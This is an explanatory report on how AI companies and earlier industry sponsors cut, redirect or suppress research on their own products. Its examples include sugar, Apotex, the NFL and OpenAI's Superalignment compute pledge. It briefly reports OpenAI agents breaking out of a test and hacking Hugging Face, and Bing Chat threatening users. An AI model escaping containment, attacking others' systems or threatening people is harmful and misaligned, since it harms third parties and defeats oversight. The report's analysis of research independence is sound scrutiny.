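# How AI companies withdraw or redirect funding for safety research, and the safeguards against it

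## Who pays for AI safety research, and what the payer controls

AI safety research examines whether AI systems cause harm or behave in ways their developers did not intend, and how to prevent this. It ranges from testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon to studying how prolonged use affects teenagers. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, pay for a large part of this work. They also control most of what researchers need to do it: the models, the records of how people use them, and compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study a model. These companies are therefore sponsoring research into their own products, and they can reduce, redirect or end their support, sometimes because a result is unwelcome and sometimes for unrelated reasons.

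### How the support reaches researchers

Most company support goes to in-house teams. The company employs the researchers, gives them compute and decides what they study, and a manager can move them to other work without breaking any agreement.

Companies also give money to universities and nonprofits, either as gifts, which usually carry few conditions, or under contracts that specify the work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money or awards from them. Sometimes several companies pay into a pooled fund, and a separate body chooses the projects. Some nonprofits that test AI models refuse company money or limit how much they accept.

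In-kind support is support other than money, such as compute, data, free use of a model or early access to an unreleased one. It can matter more to an outside researcher than a grant, because a grant can't buy access to an unreleased model. It is also the easiest support to take away. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) notes that researchers at poorer universities often depend on the free tiers of commercial systems, which companies can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time.

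Charities tied to the companies are hard to classify as either company or independent funders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved, but it had not yet explained who would govern the fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). The wealth of such charities depends on the share price of a company whose products their grantees may criticise.

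### How much money there is

Nobody knows precisely how much each kind of funder spends on AI safety research. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an AI-assisted wiki page, gives rough estimates for 2025 of $400–700 million inside the leading AI companies, $150–250 million from philanthropic funders, $100–200 million from governments and $50–100 million from universities.

The philanthropic range looks too low. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts the 2025 giving of one foundation, Coefficient Giving, at $400 million. The funders in its table total about $550 million for 2025 and close to $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These totals are also uncertain, because the compiler warns that many entries are guesses and that some money may be counted twice, as when one fund gives through another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation,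 which gave nothing in 2025. That figure is extrapolated from $130 million in grants so far and also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Much of the remaining money pays for policy work and training, so the total for research itself is smaller.

Company spending is even harder to estimate. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, written in 2023, multiplied the estimated size of four companies' safety teams by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads, which gave about $32 million a year. Headcounts have grown since. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson reprinted in Mint, reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had used LinkedIn profiles and other public pages to identify 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind,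 Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but declined to give a better one. At the 2023 cost of $400,000 to $600,000 a person, 373 staff would cost about $150 million to $225 million a year.

That sum leaves out most of the compute, which may be the larger expense. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, 6% of which would be $300 million. This is only an illustration, since it applies one company's share to another company's budget from two years earlier, but it suggests that a shift of a few percentage points at one company can be worth more than a large foundation's annual giving.

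The total also depends on what counts as safety spending. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring is closer to operating a system than to research, but a company could reasonably include it. Counting published papers doesn't solve the problem, because the companies publish little of the work that makes their models stronger. Anthropic has proposed a remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which names the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

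### Money, access and publication

A sponsor can control a project's money, its access to models and data, and its right to publish. In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield gives a university group $500,000 over two years to study how its chatbot talks to teenagers about dieting. It also gives the group an account on an unreleased version and a set of anonymised conversations. In month fourteen, the group finds that the chatbot stops giving cautions in long conversations. Larkfield plans to start selling the chatbot to schools in month eighteen.

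Larkfield could stop the study by cutting the money. If the contract has an at-will termination clause, which lets the sponsor end funding without giving a reason, it would only need to send a short letter. The university could not keep the postdoctoral researcher who runs the analysis, and half the conversations would go unread. Larkfield could also keep paying but close the group's account or retire the version under test, leaving the group with nothing to measure. Or it could let the group finish and rely on a clause that makes publication depend on its approval. Its lawyers could then delay the paper by asking for changes and more time, and the schools would sign before anyone outside had read it.

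Protection against one of these moves does little against the others. A contractual right to publish without the sponsor's approval would stop the sponsor's lawyers from blocking a paper, but it would not reopen a closed account or pay a postdoc.

### When the sponsor also holds the data

In most industries, sponsors control research money but not all the evidence. A cigarette maker could pay friendly scientists, but it could not stop hospitals from counting lung cancers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology is different because the same companies control both the money and the evidence. It compares this to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

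Evidence of harm can lead to regulation that reduces a company's profits. Technology companies are also likely to see the harm first, because their products routinely record what users do. Their researchers work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so a company can release the favourable studies and withhold the rest without falsifying anything. Outsiders need the company's data to check its findings, but Meta has shut CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, and X has ended affordable academic access and told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Companies also have far more money for research. Meta reported $43.8 billion of research and development spending in 2024 alone, while US federal grants for the study of misinformation totalled $267 million over four years.

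Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that none of this requires corrupt scientists. A company can fund researchers whose honest methods already tend to give answers it likes, and then not interfere with their work, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. These researchers' careers prosper, and they become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. A sponsor that chooses researchers well will seldom need to cancel a grant, so counting cancellations would miss much of its influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) raises the related worry that industry's incentives affect which questions researchers think are worth asking and which answers earn grants and tenure.

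The case is an argument built on examples, mostly from social media, with no estimate of how often companies bury research. Known leaks plausibly point to a much larger volume of hidden research, but that volume is unmeasured. The case also applies only partly to AI, because outsiders can find many faults without permission. Anyone can question a released chatbot, and anyone with enough hardware can study a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download. But outsiders cannot get the conversation records, training data or unreleased versions, which Larkfield's researchers would have needed. Some specialists interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was neutral, but industry's access to data from products in use remained hard to match. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see real value in collaboration, and ask for disclosure,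 independent ethics review and legal rights to data rather than a firewall.

### Withdrawal, redirection and suppression

Withdrawal means ending or not renewing support. Redirection means keeping the support but changing the question, the team's place in the company or the use made of the results. Suppression means keeping results from the public by refusing to approve publication, deleting findings or delaying their release until they no longer matter. Each can happen without the others. Larkfield could end the grant and let the group publish what it had, which is withdrawal. It could renew the grant on condition that the group study the chatbot's help with homework, which is redirection. Or it could pay the grant in full and block the paper, which is suppression.

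Redirection is the hardest to notice because the budget may grow and no one has to cancel a project. Chesterman and Loy report that corporate research on AI safety concentrates on work done before release, such as testing models and aligning them with their developers' aims, and that research on problems that appear after release, such as bias, is less likely to receive support.

A company that publishes nothing about a safety problem has not necessarily suppressed research. Casper and colleagues recount that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on them, to the dismay of many researchers. Microsoft failed to disclose what went wrong, but the missing report does not show whether it also held back a finished study.

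### What may lead to a cut

Critics worry most about findings that threaten a company's sales, a launch or its legal position. How the company responds depends largely on whether it can afford a remedy. A developer that finds a cheap fix may be glad to announce both the fault and the repair. The asbestos and oil companies that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss kept quiet about harms they had found but could not remedy while preserving their profits. The fear of such findings can also limit research before it begins. Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators.

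Safety research has to compete for compute even when there is no bad news. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users in 2025, and safety research has to win its share against both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking extra compute for safety from customers, who then get poorer service, and taking it from capabilities research, which delays the next model. Which is the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers stand to gain once the next models arrive. In Gan's baseline, an unslowed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and taking compute from customers early lowers that chance to 51%. These are outputs of a model with assumed inputs, but they show why a lab under commercial pressure sees compute for safety as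 a loss to its customers or its capabilities research.

The share can also rise. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training toward safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an interview in MIT Technology Review. A company that makes such a shift by internal decision can also reverse it.

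A project with only one senior defender is vulnerable when that person leaves. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it 20% of the company's compute, and dissolved it within a year, as both men left. It is hard to tell which came first, since leaders may leave because support has already weakened. In *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 苗 (2026) counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI in the two years to July 2026.

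A change of strategy can break up a safety team even when nobody intends to punish it. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a smaller successor group, and moved its six members to research and product teams. Chen later placed all the safety teams under the vice-president for research and safety, and said that this would bring safety into decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. That may be true, but it also leaves no separate team whose budget an outsider could follow.

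Safety researchers need to see the information a competitor would most like to see, so a company worried about leaks can narrow access for both staff and outsiders. Vague rules are enough to make people drop a project without being told to. Three researchers who said in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired them wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

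### Why motive is hard to establish

These conditions tend to occur together. Suppose Larkfield's letter comes in month fifteen, when the launch is close, compute is short and the vice-president who championed the grant has just resigned. Any of these would explain the letter. The people who know which one mattered have signed non-disclosure agreements, and the contract does not require a reason. An accident is also possible. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data, and after several papers had appeared, the dataset turned out to lack nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that Meta intended either problem.

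The timing of a funding cut is the easiest evidence to get about a sponsor's motive, and the weakest. A cut the week after the sponsor receives a damaging draft is suspicious, but sponsors also set budgets on fixed dates, and some of those dates will fall just after a finding by chance.

A company's stated reason is more informative when outsiders can compare it with the company's other conduct. Facebook cited privacy when it restricted academics' access to data, yet it gave less restricted data to private companies for free. This comparison undermines the privacy explanation but does not show Facebook's real reason.

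Finding out what happened to comparable work takes more investigation. If Larkfield closed all its university grants in the same quarter, the dieting study's finding probably wasn't the reason. If only that grant ended, the finding becomes the more likely explanation. Published research can be compared in a similar way. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study that found benefits to users' well-being. A later collaboration between Meta and academics, studying possible harms to the 2020 US election, applied a stricter correction. After that correction, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.015 before, 0.076 after). The standards were uneven, but correcting for many comparisons is sound practice, so the difference doesn't establish intent.

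Internal documents are the best evidence because they can record who decided what, and why, but even they may not be enough. Meta employees gave Congress files to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A memo giving the reason for the deletions might settle that dispute, but proof that they happened would not. Such memos seldom leave a company except through a leak or a court order, often long after the decision, and AI companies have had far less time to accumulate them than cigarette or asbestos makers.

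## How sponsors in other industries ended research that threatened their products

Companies in older industries have left more records that could establish a sponsor's motive. In three cases, from sugar, medicines and American football, letters, contracts or accounts survive from about the time a sponsor stopped paying for research on its own product. These records vary considerably in how much they prove.

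### Project 259

In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, began paying for an experiment on rats at the University of Birmingham in England. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed its history from the industry's internal documents in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*. Scientists were then arguing over whether sucrose, ordinary table sugar, raised blood fats more than starch did, which mattered because blood fats are linked to heart disease. The foundation had already secretly funded a 1967 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that discounted the evidence against sugar. John Hickson, the foundation's vice-president of research, suspected that gut bacteria might explain the difference between sucrose and starch, and the foundation funded the rat experiment to find out.

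The test required rats without gut bacteria. W.F.R. Pover, who led the project, kept the animals in isolators, fed them a high-sugar diet and compared their triglycerides (a type of blood fat) with those of rats on a standard feed of cereal, soybean and fish meal. The next step was to expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides then rose, it would mean the bacteria were responsible.

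An early side experiment produced the first result that was awkward for the foundation. Rats on the standard high-starch feed had more of a substance in their urine that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than sugar-fed rats did. Other researchers had associated high levels of that enzyme with bladder cancer. The foundation's 1969 research report described the result as "one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference" between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch. In August 1970 Pover reported that the germ-free rats on sugar had much lower triglycerides than the comparison animals, with no overlap between the groups. Pover needed about 18 more weeks to finish the decisive step.

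The grant ran out in September, about three months too early. The foundation had spent $29,304 over 27 months, or about $188,000 in 2016 dollars. On 10 September, Hickson told industry executives how useful each project's findings had been to the industry, and rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not approve the 12 further weeks, which would have cost roughly $3,000 at its previous rate of spending. Pover hoped to find other funding. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

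The sugar industry had good commercial reasons to want the project to stop. A completed study would have supported the case that sugar raises triglycerides. The cancer result was potentially worse, because under a 1958 US law any food that caused cancer in animals could lose its official status as safe. In October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had removed that status from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that had taken a large share of sugar's market, after rats on high doses developed bladder tumours.

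Still, no document that Kearns and colleagues quote gives the reason for the decision. The project was late because equipment had arrived late, the foundation had already extended it once, and Hickson assessed it as part of a wider review while the organisation was restructuring. Any funder might drop a project in those circumstances. But the foundation treated the results as meaningful in its internal reports, and as late as 1974 it summarised them as a sign that gut bacteria turned sugar into blood fats. Kearns and colleagues conclude that doubts about quality did not drive the decision. They say they do not know why nothing was published afterwards. Pover may have failed to find a new funder, or may have finished the work and found it unpublishable.

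The findings were also limited. The germ-free rats differed from the comparison group in both diet and bacteria, so the unfinished step mattered, and no rat in the project is known to have developed a tumour. Hickson could fairly have called the evidence preliminary, although it remained so partly because of the foundation's decision.

### Apotex and Nancy Olivieri

The Canadian drug company Apotex told a regulator in writing why it had ended research on its drug deferiprone. The drug was for people with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease that requires regular transfusions. The transfusions load the body with iron, which damages the organs. The standard treatment for this iron buildup in the 1990s required an infusion pump for 8 to 12 hours a day, according to Apotex's *Canadian scientists honored for role in breakthrough drug* (2017), whereas patients could swallow deferiprone as a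 pill.

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, began a pilot study of the drug in 1989 with public money and pills that a university chemist made for her. The next stage needed a corporate sponsor. In 1993 Apotex acquired the right to develop the drug and agreed to pay for a randomised trial against the standard treatment. It also supported the pilot, which became a long-term study. The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a three-member committee that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set up. The contract for the randomised trial let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended, which university policy allowed. The contract for the long-term study had no confidentiality clause. Both let Apotex end the work at any time.

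In early 1996 Olivieri saw in the long-term data that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, so their iron could build up again. Apotex disputed the finding. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to tell the patients, and on 20 May she submitted new consent forms that explained the risk. On 24 May Apotex ended both trials "effective immediately", demanded the return of the remaining pills and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

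Apotex explained that it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients", and gave the Canadian drug regulator the same reason. In 1998, when applying for licences to sell the drug, it instead told regulators that it had ended the trials mainly because Olivieri had broken the trial rules. CAUT's committee did not believe this. Apotex itself said it had detected most of the alleged breaches after the trials ended. It had signed a two-year contract to continue the long-term study only half a year before ending the trials, and in 1997 it had used the same data to argue that the drug was safe and effective. The committee took no position on whether serious breaches had occurred, a question then before a European court.

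Apotex had scientific arguments for its position. Michael Spino, the vice-president who dealt with Olivieri, argued that the new forms would misinform patients, and said that the chair had refused the company's request for the full ethics board to consider the matter. According to Spino, doctors at the other trial sites had seen Olivieri's report and did not think it serious enough to notify their own boards. A panel of four experts that Apotex convened in July 1996 favoured the company's interpretation, although two of them later publicly cast doubt on that conclusion. European regulators approved deferiprone in the late 1990s. Canada approved it in February 2015 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate, according to ApoPharma (2015), the company selling the drug, of which Spino was by then president. By 2017, Apotex counted more than 60 countries that had approved it. The dispute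 over the evidence lasted for years, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2011) was still telling the FDA that the manufacturer's data did not show the drug to be safe and effective for its intended patients.

None of this justifies the decision to end the trials. The committee argued that an investigator with reasonable grounds for seeing a risk must tell the participants, even if she later turns out to be wrong, because otherwise they have not given informed consent to continue. If Apotex thought the finding was mistaken, it could have collected more data. Instead it closed the only two trials of the drug that had measured patients' liver iron and examined their liver tissue from the start, and those trials were the best way to learn who was right.

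Apotex never funded Olivieri again, but it kept supporting her co-investigator, Gideon Koren. The committee traced about $250,000 that reached his research accounts after the terminations. Koren had assured Olivieri that he agreed with her, but he then published analyses of data from the ended trials that found the drug effective and safe, and he did not disclose Apotex's support. This looks like the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe across whole fields, except that it happened between two researchers on the same project.

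Apotex's threats against Olivieri continued for years. When she sent the company two draft conference abstracts in August 1996, it refused its consent and wrote that her "unfounded allegations may have ramifications on the commercial viability of this product". She met the regulator that month anyway and presented her results in December. She could do this because the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence body for doctors, had agreed to defend her if Apotex sued. The abstracts covered only 18 and 26 patients, but the second showed a statistically significant disadvantage against the standard drug. The contract for the long-term study did not require her to keep anything confidential, but nobody used this argument, the simplest available to her. The hospital had not examined the contracts in detail.

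The hospital and the University of Toronto did not give Nancy Olivieri effective help until early 1999. The university had been discussing a donation from Apotex towards a biomedical research centre costing about $92 million. The donation would have been the largest in the university's history, but the two sides suspended talks after the dispute became public in 1998. The university had a conflict of interest whether or not the prospective donation caused its inaction.

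The inquiries disagreed. Arnold Naimark, whom the hospital appointed, reported in December 1998 that Olivieri had failed to tell the ethics board about a second risk, liver scarring, which she had identified in early 1997. Times Higher Education's *Hospital drugs inquiry* reported that Naimark had not disclosed lobbying the government in support of Apotex while president of another university. CAUT's committee, whose members worked unpaid, cleared Olivieri in 2001. CAUT is a teachers' association with its own interest in academic freedom, but Ontario's medical regulator, relying on an independent panel of specialists, also found that she had met a reasonable standard of care (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002, *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*). The university's dean of medicine, David Naylor, then dismissed the hospital's complaints against her.

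Naimark and two co-reviewers answered that Apotex had ended only its sponsorship and that the long-term study went on without the company. They argued that a right to terminate a trial "does not mean that one necessarily has the power". Thompson and colleagues replied that nobody could have followed the trial plan, because Apotex owned the development rights and had taken back the pills. After the previous dean mediated, Apotex again supplied the drug to patients who seemed to be benefiting, but as emergency treatment outside any trial, and it interrupted that supply in the autumn of 1996.

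The case changed some rules. The university and its affiliated hospitals banned contract clauses that let sponsors suppress or censor results, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. In *The deferiprone controversy*, Naylor (2002) reported steady progress on the committee's recommendations. In the same period, leading medical journals set rules for contracts between authors and sponsors. A ban on suppression clauses would have removed much of Apotex's legal threat, but it would not have kept the trials open.

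### The NFL and the brain study

In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million for research to the foundation that raises private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. One candidate for the money was a seven-year, $16 million study to find ways of diagnosing chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) in living people. CTE is a degenerative brain disease that repeated blows to the head can lead to, and doctors can confirm it only after death. The league declined to pay for the study before it had produced any findings, and the study went ahead without the league's money.

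The league's right to choose which research to fund depends on what it had promised. Officials had presented the gift as unrestricted, but ESPN found that audited financial statements listed it as "conditional". Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH's neurology institute, twice told the broadcaster that the league could decide whether to fund specific research. But Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence the study. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the agreement clearly barred the league from weighing in on the choice of grants.

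In a statement quoted on the league's own website, in *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study*, league spokesman Brian McCarthy rejected the allegations and said there had been concerns about the nature of the study and possible conflicts of interest. Three months later, the committee's Republican leaders asked for an independent review and suggested that NIH officials had themselves involved the league throughout (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016, *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*).

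Both parties may have been partly right. A written agreement can forbid a sponsor to pick the winners while the officials who depend on its money let it choose which winners it pays. The league's concerns may have been sincere, but a test for CTE in living people could have shown how many players had the disease, so the league had an obvious interest in who ran the study and how. The evidence establishes that the league turned the study down and that the terms were unclear, but not why the league refused. The harm was smaller than in Toronto because the NIH did not depend on the league for money or patients.

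### A company that left because of the scandal

The brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew $15 million from an alcohol study in June 2018, in a case that only outwardly resembled the others. The NIH had planned a $100 million trial that would assign thousands of people to have one drink a day or abstain, and follow their health for six years. According to Williams, in *Anheuser-Busch Won't Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*, NIH staff had courted drinks companies by suggesting the trial could show that regular drinking was good for people. Press reports exposed this, the NIH suspended enrolment, and the brewer pulled out a few weeks later.

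The trial had produced no results that threatened the company. If anything, critics worried that its design would favour the sponsors. Within days of the company's withdrawal, the NIH shut the study down because its dealings with the industry had put its impartiality in doubt. A count of sponsors that withdrew from research on their own products would include this case, and would wrongly treat it as evidence that sponsors end research that threatens them.

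### What the Cochrane review measured

Single cases cannot show how often sponsors behave like this. The largest body of evidence on company-funded research comes from medicine, where published trials usually name their funders. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, gathered 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies funded by others. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

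Lundh's team found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The team rated the first estimate as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. It could say almost nothing about harms, since only four papers contributed and the interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, where 1 would mean no difference.

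Company-funded studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83). Cochrane's reviewers inferred a bias that the standard checks do not detect. Lisa Bero, one of the five reviewers, told Medical Xpress (*Industry funding biases drug trial*, 2017) that researchers had no validated way to measure this bias.

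The review does not show that fear of losing money produced the favourable results, because several causes could produce the same ratio. Suppose there are 100 company trials and 100 independent ones, and half of each are unfavourable to the product. If the companies quietly ended 21 of their 50 unfavourable trials, 50 of the remaining 79 would be favourable, which is 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27. But the companies could reach nearly the same ratio without ending any trials, by choosing comparisons weak enough to turn 13 or 14 trials in their favour. There is good evidence that companies choose such comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A company might also sponsor trials of its more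 promising products, which would raise the ratio without any bias.

The terminated studies are also missing from the data. Project 259 produced no paper, so a review of published rat studies would not include it. The reviewers compared the studies' results but not their contracts, so they could not test whether researchers with weaker protection from their sponsors reported more favorable results.

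*Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, in which 20% had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28% had done so partly to slow the spread of undesired results, or about one in 18 of all the scientists surveyed. The survey's designers meant this category to include both delays that sponsors imposed and scientists' own reluctance, so the share who delayed because of sponsor pressure is smaller by an unknown amount. The same work mentions that Boots Pharmaceutical tried to block a University of California study showing that the company's thyroid drug, Synthroid, was no better than generic versions. A survey about publication delays can capture attempts at suppression like this one, but not experiments that were never finished.

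### What carries over to AI

None of these sponsors clearly had to break a contract to stop paying. The sugar foundation let a grant lapse, Apotex used a clause in both contracts, and the NFL relied on a pledge whose terms nobody had settled. Coca-Cola later wrote termination rights into its agreements with universities. AI companies' outside grants can work the same way, so a researcher with a strong complaint about being threatened or silenced may still have no legal grounds to contest the loss of funding.

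The evidence was also incomplete each time, so the sponsor could reasonably object to it. AI safety findings are especially open to such objections. A developer can say that a test was unrealistic, that users rarely behave as the testers did, or that engineers have already fixed the fault. Some of those objections will be right. In Toronto, the way to settle the dispute was to keep the trials running, but the sponsor, which doubted the finding, closed them.

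Apotex's control of deferiprone is the closest parallel to an AI company's control of its models. Before 1993 a university chemist could make the drug for Olivieri. Once Apotex held the development rights and supplied the trials, she could not continue them without the company, even with public funding. An AI developer has more control, because no one outside the company can make a copy of an unreleased model.

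A finding about sugar or a drug remains relevant for decades. In 2017, Kearns and colleagues could still suggest that scientists follow up questions Pover had left open in 1970. A finding about one version of a chatbot loses much of its use when the company replaces that version, perhaps within months, so an AI developer gains more from a short delay than Apotex could have.

Olivieri also had protections that an AI researcher may lack. An ethics board directed her to disclose the risk, a drug regulator could receive her data, and her lawyers could argue that, because of her duty to her patients, the public interest overrode confidentiality. Her trials still never resumed. Researchers who study conversation records seldom have patients, and an ethics board that approved such a study would not normally order a warning to everyone who uses the chatbot.

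The researchers in these cases all worked for someone other than the sponsor. Olivieri kept a hospital post and a professorship that Apotex could not take away, although the hospital temporarily removed her as director of her clinical programme. In-house AI safety researchers have no such outside post, and when their company ends a project, there may be no termination letter for a later inquiry to find.

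## Safety teams inside AI companies: promised computing power, budgets and reorganisations

Managers at AI companies reassign researchers and computing power during routine planning, so an in-house safety team can lose much of its capacity without anyone announcing a cut. The best public evidence of how this happens comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which started in July 2023 with a public promise of computing power and lasted ten months.

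### How a team gets people and compute

A team needs headcount, which is permission to employ a certain number of people. When someone resigns, managers can refill the post, give it to another team or leave it empty, so a team can shrink through resignations alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as a person. He said about 16 were left by August. He did not think anyone had coordinated this, and described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The count is one critic's estimate, but if it is right, the group lost nearly half its members in eight months.

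Safety researchers also need compute, because much safety research consists of experiments on large models. A researcher might train a model to misbehave on purpose, then check whether the company's tests catch it. Without enough compute, researchers can still write papers and experiment on small models, but small models may not have the faults that matter in large ones.

According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI's leadership reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, teams could request "flex" compute, which was extra capacity for new projects, but leadership could refuse. Quarterly budgets suit a company whose needs change quickly, but they are awkward for research because a team that starts a nine-month experiment has to get its compute approved twice more before the experiment ends.

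The executives who decide these requests for compute are also responsible for the next model and product. Kahn's sources said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to get compute from them.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a four-year plan for the team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team would build an AI system roughly as good at safety research as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To trust that system, the team would need a training method that worked on tasks too hard for people to judge, and ways of searching the system for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods could detect them. Each step needed a lot of compute, so the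 plan depended on the team receiving the computing power OpenAI had promised.

The announcement's opening paragraph promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", and a later paragraph repeated the pledge but added "over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

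OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many readers probably took this to mean a fifth of all its compute. The announcement did not say when the team would get it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. It was also unclear who would receive the compute. The announcement called the new team OpenAI's main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", so OpenAI could have counted other teams' work towards the pledge.

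An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute, uses all of them in the first year, and then triples its compute every year. It promises a safety team 20 of the original 100 units over four years, or 5 units a year. The company can keep this promise in full while the team's share of its compute falls from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. If compute doubled each year instead, the team's share would still fall to 0.6% by the fourth year.

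The table applies the three readings that Kahn's source mentioned to the same invented company, and adds a promise based on each year's total.

| What the team gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Company total* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |
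| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because AI companies sign contracts for computing capacity long before it is delivered. OpenAI did not say whether it was counting capacity it had ordered but not yet received. If the invented company had already contracted for 400 units over the four years, a fifth would be 80 units, as in the fourth row.

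A promise tied to current compute would have kept its value. OpenAI could have written, for instance: "In every quarter until June 2027, the Superalignment team will receive at least 20% of all the compute the company uses." The team's allocation would then grow with the company's use. The company could not leave most of the compute until the end, because the promise applies to every quarter, or count other people's work, because it names the team. The promise would also need a unit of measurement that accounts for chip speed, or the company could provide the slowest fifth of its chips. It should specify who gets the compute if the company closes the team, and require the company to publish a figure that outsiders could check.

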